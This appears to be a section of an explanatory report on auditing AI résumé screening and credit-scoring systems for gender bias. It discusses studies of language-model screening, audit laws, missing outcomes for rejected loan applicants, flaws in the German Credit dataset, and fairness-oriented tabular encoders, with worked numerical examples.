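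*Automating inequality?*, a November 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* from researchers at Bocconi University, found this pattern in language models that wrote and screened résumés. Elass (2024) preregistered the study's three conditions in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*: the model learns that the applicant is a woman, that the applicant is a man, or neither. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that the baseline experiment produced 35,280 résumés with six models in 98 occupations, which works out to 60 for each model in each occupation.

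The average gender gap in screening scores was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and had an advantage in some female-dominated ones. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), puts the gap at about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. Where women were under 10% of the workforce, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. The models also recommended salaries that differed by an average of 1.6%, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000.

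Telling a model to be neutral left much of the bias in place, and telling it to favour women overcorrected by more than 20% of the score. More detail about education and experience reduced some differences in what the models wrote, but did not remove every difference in how they assessed candidates.

After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify a résumé's intended gender 81% of the time. A writing tool can therefore add gender cues to an application before the employer's encoder receives it. An audit of that encoder would count those cues as inherited, even though the applicant's career may contain none of them.

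The experiment used artificial applications in English, with the US labour market as its reference, and the results varied between models. The assessments came directly from language models, so the experiment doesn't measure what an embedding adds to a trained classifier.

Other studies differ on which gender AI screening favours. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes 27 tests of résumé retrieval across three language models and nine occupations. Résumés with men's names had the advantage in 14 tests and those with women's names in three, while selection rates were equal in the other ten. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, studied 29 models and 177 occupations and found an advantage for women nearly three times as large as in earlier experiments with human recruiters.

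These studies differ in their models, their methods and the occupations they cover. If the gap favours men in some occupations and women in others, the choice of occupations can determine which gender the average favours. Carrasco Farré thinks this explains why earlier findings contradicted each other. He argues that audits should examine each occupation separately, because a system could pass an audit of averages and still be unfair in every occupation.

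Candidate order can affect a model's choice more than gender does. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 54.8% of comparisons between a woman and a man, but it chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. An auditor of such a system should present every pair in both orders. Otherwise, a chance imbalance in who came first could look like gender bias.

### What the law asks auditors to measure

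New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use to screen people for jobs or promotion. *Bias in AI systems*, a review of fairness research, cites it as an example of a law that requires transparency and auditability. The rules the city adopted in 2023 and began enforcing that July require an independent bias audit no more than a year before an employer uses the tool. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

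Under those rules, the auditor measures outcomes by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. The law sets no minimum ratio. If a tool produces scores rather than decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a disparity at the top of the ranking. In the payroll firm's example, the top half contains 50 women and 50 men, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.00, but only seven of the 20 people who get interviews are women.

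The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, which will bring duties on bias mitigation, transparency and human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for recruitment systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act goes beyond outcomes by requiring providers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination. Neither law requires a gender probe, an association score or a comparison with raw features. An employer could therefore comply with both and still not know how much of a gap came from the encoder.

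## Applying the measurements to credit

A loan application is mostly a table, with fields for income, debts, length of employment and past payments, and little free text. An auditor can therefore train a classifier directly on the original columns and use it as a baseline for any embedding. Repayment is also a more objective label than the managers' opinions used in hiring, but a lender observes it only for people who received loans.

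Many lenders also don't hold data on gender. In 2019, Apple Card refused to raise a woman's credit limit but gave her husband, whose credit record was worse, a limit 20 times as high as hers. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* recounts that New York's financial regulator found no violation of fair lending law, because the company had not used gender data to develop its algorithms. A model can produce a gender gap without receiving gender data, and a lender without that data can't measure the gap.

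### Missing outcomes for rejected applicants

Suppose a lender tests a new system on old applications from 100 women and 100 men. Under its previous system, the lender gave loans to 50 of the women and 80 of the men. The lender cannot observe the facts in the two rows marked "unknown".

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Received a loan and repaid it | 45 | 70 |
| Of these, approved by the new system | 36 | 56 |
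| Rejected, but would have repaid (unknown) | 30 | 5 |
| Of these, approved by the new system (unknown) | 6 | 1 |
| All applicants approved by the new system | 46 | 64 |

Among people who repaid, the new system approves 36/45 of the women and 56/70 of the men. Both rates are 0.80, so the equal opportunity gap appears to be zero. With the rejected applicants included, the true positive rate is 42/75 = 0.56 for women and 57/75 = 0.76 for men, a gap of −0.20. The old system rejected far more creditworthy women than men, and the new one mostly repeats those rejections.

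The gap in approval rates is 0.46 − 0.64 = −0.18. It doesn't use repayment outcomes, so the missing ones can't distort it.

The lender can still bound the equal opportunity gap. Suppose the new system approves eight of the 50 women and three of the 20 men whom the old one rejected. Depending on which of those 70 people would have repaid, the true positive rate could range from 0.41 to 0.83 for women and from 0.64 to 0.81 for men. The gap lies between −0.39 and +0.19, so the lender can't even tell from its records which gender the system favours.

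Lending to a random sample of people the system would reject would narrow that range, but some of those loans would not be repaid. A cheaper option is to check how rejected applicants repaid other lenders, but this leaves out anyone every lender refused. Lenders also use "reject inference", which estimates the missing outcomes from borrowers with similar records. It assumes that rejected applicants would have behaved like those borrowers, but the lender doesn't know whether they would have.

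*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Bartlett, Nyarko and Goel, 2025) proposes using profit to measure discrimination in loan pricing. If loans to women earn more than loans to men, the lender may be charging women more than their risk justifies. Only loans that were made generate profit, so the measure can't show whether the lender wrongly rejected more women than men.

### Two popular benchmarks

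The German Credit dataset contains 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. *Algorithmic fairness datasets* (Fabris et al.) lists it with Adult and Compas as the three datasets that fairness researchers use most. Everyone in the dataset had already received a loan, so an approval-rate gap computed on it describes borrowers rather than applicants.

The sample also has a much higher share of bad loans, 300 in 1,000, than the bank had. Suppose 4% of women and 6% of men default in a bank's full records, and a researcher builds a sample with eight times as many bad loans per good loan as the records have. The default rates become 25% and 34%, so the difference between them grows from 2 points to almost 9. The parity gap of a classifier that satisfies equalized odds grows in proportion, more than fourfold, while its true positive rates don't change.

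The dataset also has no usable gender field, which is a worse problem for gender research. One column combines sex with marital status. The code table that the UCI Machine Learning Repository originally published with the data assigned each code to a single sex, so the column appeared to identify women. Ulrike Grömping corrected the codes in a 2019 report. The repository's revised version, *South German Credit* (2019), explains that single men share a code with women who are not single. It adds that widows are hard to place because the code table doesn't list them in any female category.

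Counting everyone with the shared code as a woman can widen or narrow the measured gap. Suppose 180 women and 120 single men have the code, and a researcher counts all 300 as women and compares them with 500 other men. A model rates 80% of those 500 men and 60% of the 180 women as good risks.

| Single men rated as good risks | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| 50% | −0.14 | −0.24 |

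Much of the measured gap in the second row is a difference between single men and other men. Correcting for this requires knowing which of the 300 are women, which the dataset doesn't record.

Fabris et al. found that many researchers kept extracting sex from the column after the correction appeared, and they consider such experiments "noisy at best". That seems to understate the problem, because a gender gap computed from this column isn't a measurement of gender, and averaging over more seeds won't fix that. If Arzaghi and colleagues took gender from it, their mixed German Credit results after concept unlearning are not evidence about gender either.

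Many studies avoid the column by using age as the protected attribute, often comparing people above and below 25. Their results may be sound, but they don't show how a system treats women.

Adult records sex, but it contains no loans, and a high income doesn't show that someone would repay one. Fabris et al. call its income-prediction task contrived and warn that accuracy and fairness are very sensitive to the arbitrary $50,000 threshold. The Taiwanese credit-card data used by Parikh et al. are closer to lending because they record defaults, though only among people who already had cards.

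### Models trained with and without gender

*Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) simulates decisions on non-mortgage loans using a large public dataset from Home Credit, an international lender. The researchers trained logistic regressions and machine-learning models under different legal regimes. Some regimes allowed gender as an input, some allowed the lender to collect it but not use it in individual decisions, and others banned both collecting and using it.

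Leaving gender out made the results worse for women. Discrimination increased nearly 2.8 times and profit fell by about 0.25%, according to one of the researchers in INSEAD Knowledge. The same account gives an example of how this can happen, in which women with three years of work experience are as creditworthy as men with five, but most past borrowers are men. A model without gender gives everyone with three years' experience the same rating, based mainly on how men with that experience repaid.

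Some invented repayment rates make the mechanism clearer. Among people with three years' experience, suppose that 96% of women and 86% of men repay, and that the lender requires 90%. If women are 20% of past borrowers, a model without gender predicts

0.20 × 0.96 + 0.80 × 0.86 = 0.88

and rejects everyone in the group, including the women who meet the standard. If the lender rebalances its training data so that half the borrowers are women, the prediction rises to 0.91 and the model accepts everyone. More women get loans, but so do men whose repayment rate is below the standard.

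Kelley and colleagues found this kind of trade-off in their simulations. Rebalancing the training data and using gender only to choose a model's settings both reduced discrimination, but they lowered accuracy and profit to varying degrees. They also predicted each applicant's gender from other fields and gave the model that prediction. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the predictions were up to 91% accurate, and using them cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%.

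These percentages are based on positive predictive value, not demographic parity or equal opportunity. The measure compares the share of approved women who repay with the share of approved men who repay. If approved women repay more often, the lender may be holding women to a higher standard. But the two shares can also differ under a single standard. If the lender approves everyone whose chance of repaying is at least 90%, approved women might average 97% and approved men 93% because more of the women are far above the cut-off. A ratio such as 2.8 also doesn't show whether the gap was large to begin with.

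The machine-learning models discriminated less than logistic regression and were more profitable. Removing gender caused harm in logistic regression because it omitted a relevant variable, and in machine learning because it changed how the pipeline built and selected features. An auditor who compares models with and without gender should therefore rerun the whole pipeline, because deleting the gender column from a finished feature set would miss the changes to the other features.

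*The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?* (Andreeva and Matuszyk, 2019) reports a similar result for car loans from a European bank. Removing gender didn't alter the scoring model's predictive accuracy, but it changed who got loans. The University of Edinburgh Business School (2019) reports that including gender increased the proportion of women accepted.

These results depend on how reliably women and men repay. In an interview with Ivey Business School, Kelley attributes the harm in her study to women being both more creditworthy and a minority of borrowers. Where men are the safer borrowers, the same mechanism would make a model without gender more favourable to women. Neither study tested an embedding, but both give lenders reason not to assume that a representation with less gender information will be fairer to women.

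### Flexibility or better guesses about the group

When a lender replaces a simple model with a more powerful one, a gap between groups can widen for two reasons. The new model may fit the relationship between the columns and default more closely, which changes the predictions for people whose risk the old model estimated poorly. Or it may combine columns to infer each person's group, which *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) calls triangulation.

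They studied US mortgages, and their groups are racial and ethnic, not women and men. To separate the two explanations, they compared traditional and machine-learning models of default, with and without the borrower's group as an input. The same method could work for gender. Suppose a lender finds these gaps in approval rates, in percentage points:

| | Without gender | With gender |
|---|---|---|
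| Simple model | 4 | 5 |
| Flexible model | 10 | 10 |

Switching to the flexible model widens the gap by 6 points. Adding gender to the simple model's inputs widens it by only 1 point, so more accurate inference of gender (triangulation) is unlikely to explain most of the change. If adding gender had widened the simple model's gap to 10 points, triangulation would have been the likelier explanation. This test doesn't separate triangulation from flexibility exactly, because a flexible model can combine gender with other variables in ways that a simple one can't.

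In their column for VoxEU, Fuster and colleagues conclude that flexibility was the main source of the unequal effects. These effects appeared in the interest rates that lenders offered to people who got mortgages. Machine learning benefited disadvantaged groups in the decision whether to grant a mortgage, so an audit that covered only approvals would have missed the harm.

An auditor can replace the flexible model with an embedding. Adding gender to the original columns, purely as a diagnostic, shows how much the gap changes when the classifier is given gender directly. If the embedding changes the gap much more, the encoder is probably doing more than making gender easier to infer. It may be exposing other patterns in the records, or losing information that matters more for one gender, as in the example of the two certificates. In either case, removing gender from the vectors would be a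 poor remedy.

### Learned representations of tables

Encoders for tables learn from the way columns vary together. SCARF replaces 60% of the values in a record with values from other people's records, then trains the encoder to give the damaged and original versions similar vectors. VIME trains an encoder to detect which values in a damaged record are wrong and to restore them. Either method could in principle strengthen a proxy for gender, because an encoder that can restore a missing occupation from hours worked and marital status has learned how these columns are related.

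*FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) compared these encoders with an ordinary neural network trained on the same tables. It also tested its own method, which trains the encoder to place men with favourable outcomes near women with favourable outcomes. The supervised version of the method also uses the outcomes to decide which records to push apart. The groups are women and men on Adult, but older and younger people on German Credit.

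| System | Accuracy, Adult (%) | Parity gap by gender, Adult | Accuracy, German (%) | Parity gap by age, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.5 | 0.186 | 78.5 | 0.313 |
| SCARF | 82.1 | 0.185 | 73.0 | 0.186 |
| VIME, self-supervised | 84.5 | 0.178 | 78.0 | 0.048 |
| VIME, semi-supervised | 84.3 | 0.150 | 76.5 | 0.043 |
| FairContrast, unsupervised | 84.4 | 0.120 | 78.0 | 0.030 |
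| FairContrast, supervised | 84.4 | 0.026 | 78.0 | 0.010 |

Tayebi and colleagues conclude that SCARF and VIME are about as biased as the ordinary network. This is roughly right for gender on Adult, where the encoders reduced the gap by 0.001 to 0.036, but wrong for age on German Credit, where VIME's gaps were less than a sixth of the ordinary network's. Neither encoder widened the gap on either dataset.

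In the German dataset, 70% of the loans are good, so a system that approves everyone is 70% accurate and has no parity gap. CVIB, another fairness method in the comparison, had a gap of 0.024, but its accuracy of 69.5% is no better than approving everyone. SCARF's 73% is only a little higher. VIME and FairContrast kept most of the ordinary network's accuracy, so approving nearly everyone doesn't explain their small gaps.

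The comparison still doesn't isolate what an encoder adds. The ordinary network learns its own hidden layers, so it is another learned representation rather than a classifier working directly from the columns. SCARF's encoder isn't frozen, since it keeps training on the outcome labels, and there is no randomly initialised control. The reported gaps are the largest from five runs, which makes a system with more variable results look worse even if its average gap is the same. Tayebi and colleagues report only demographic parity, so a method that looks good in the table could have widened the equal opportunity gap.

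Ravishankar, Shah and Neill (2025) also use German Credit and Adult in *Learning Representational Disparities*, but they use "representation" to mean a human decision-maker's view of a case. They model how that view differs from a fairer decision-maker's in order to nudge the human. The difference they estimate is not bias introduced by an encoder.

The direct evidence on credit and gender is limited. FairContrast compares results by gender only for income, and its credit comparison is by age. Kenfack and colleagues' results are also for income and pool gender with race and age. None of these experiments measures how a gender gap in loan decisions changes when a frozen embedding replaces the original columns. A lender would have to test this on its own applicants.

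### Gender data for testing

To run the test, the lender needs to know who is a woman. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, forbid lenders to base credit decisions on sex and generally forbid them to ask about it. But mortgage lenders have to ask, so that regulators can monitor them, and any lender may ask as part of a self-test of its compliance. US law is therefore less strict about testing than INSEAD Knowledge suggests when it describes the country as prohibiting both the collection and the use of gender data in lending. It describes the European Union as allowing collection but not use in individual decisions.

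In the EU, a directive on equal treatment in goods and services prohibits sex discrimination in lending. Data protection law doesn't place sex in the specially protected category that includes ethnicity and health, so lenders can process it for testing if they have a lawful basis and follow the ordinary rules. The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so its duty to examine data for bias will apply to them from December 2027.

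A lender without gender data can estimate gender, for instance from first names, but errors in the estimates affect the measured gap. The lender whose new system approves 46 of 100 women and 64 of 100 men has a gap of −0.18. If the estimates are wrong for a random 9% of each gender, each estimated group includes some people of the other gender, and the measured gap shrinks to −0.15.

Errors that aren't random can distort the measured gap more. A lender might estimate gender from the same columns that its lending model uses, such as length of employment. The nine women it mistakes for men could all be people with long careers whom the system approves, and the nine men it mistakes for women could all be people with short careers whom it rejects. The measured gap would be −0.36, twice the true gap. Asking even a modest random sample of applicants for their gender, where the law allows it, would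 show how often the estimates are wrong and whether the errors are correlated with the lending decisions.
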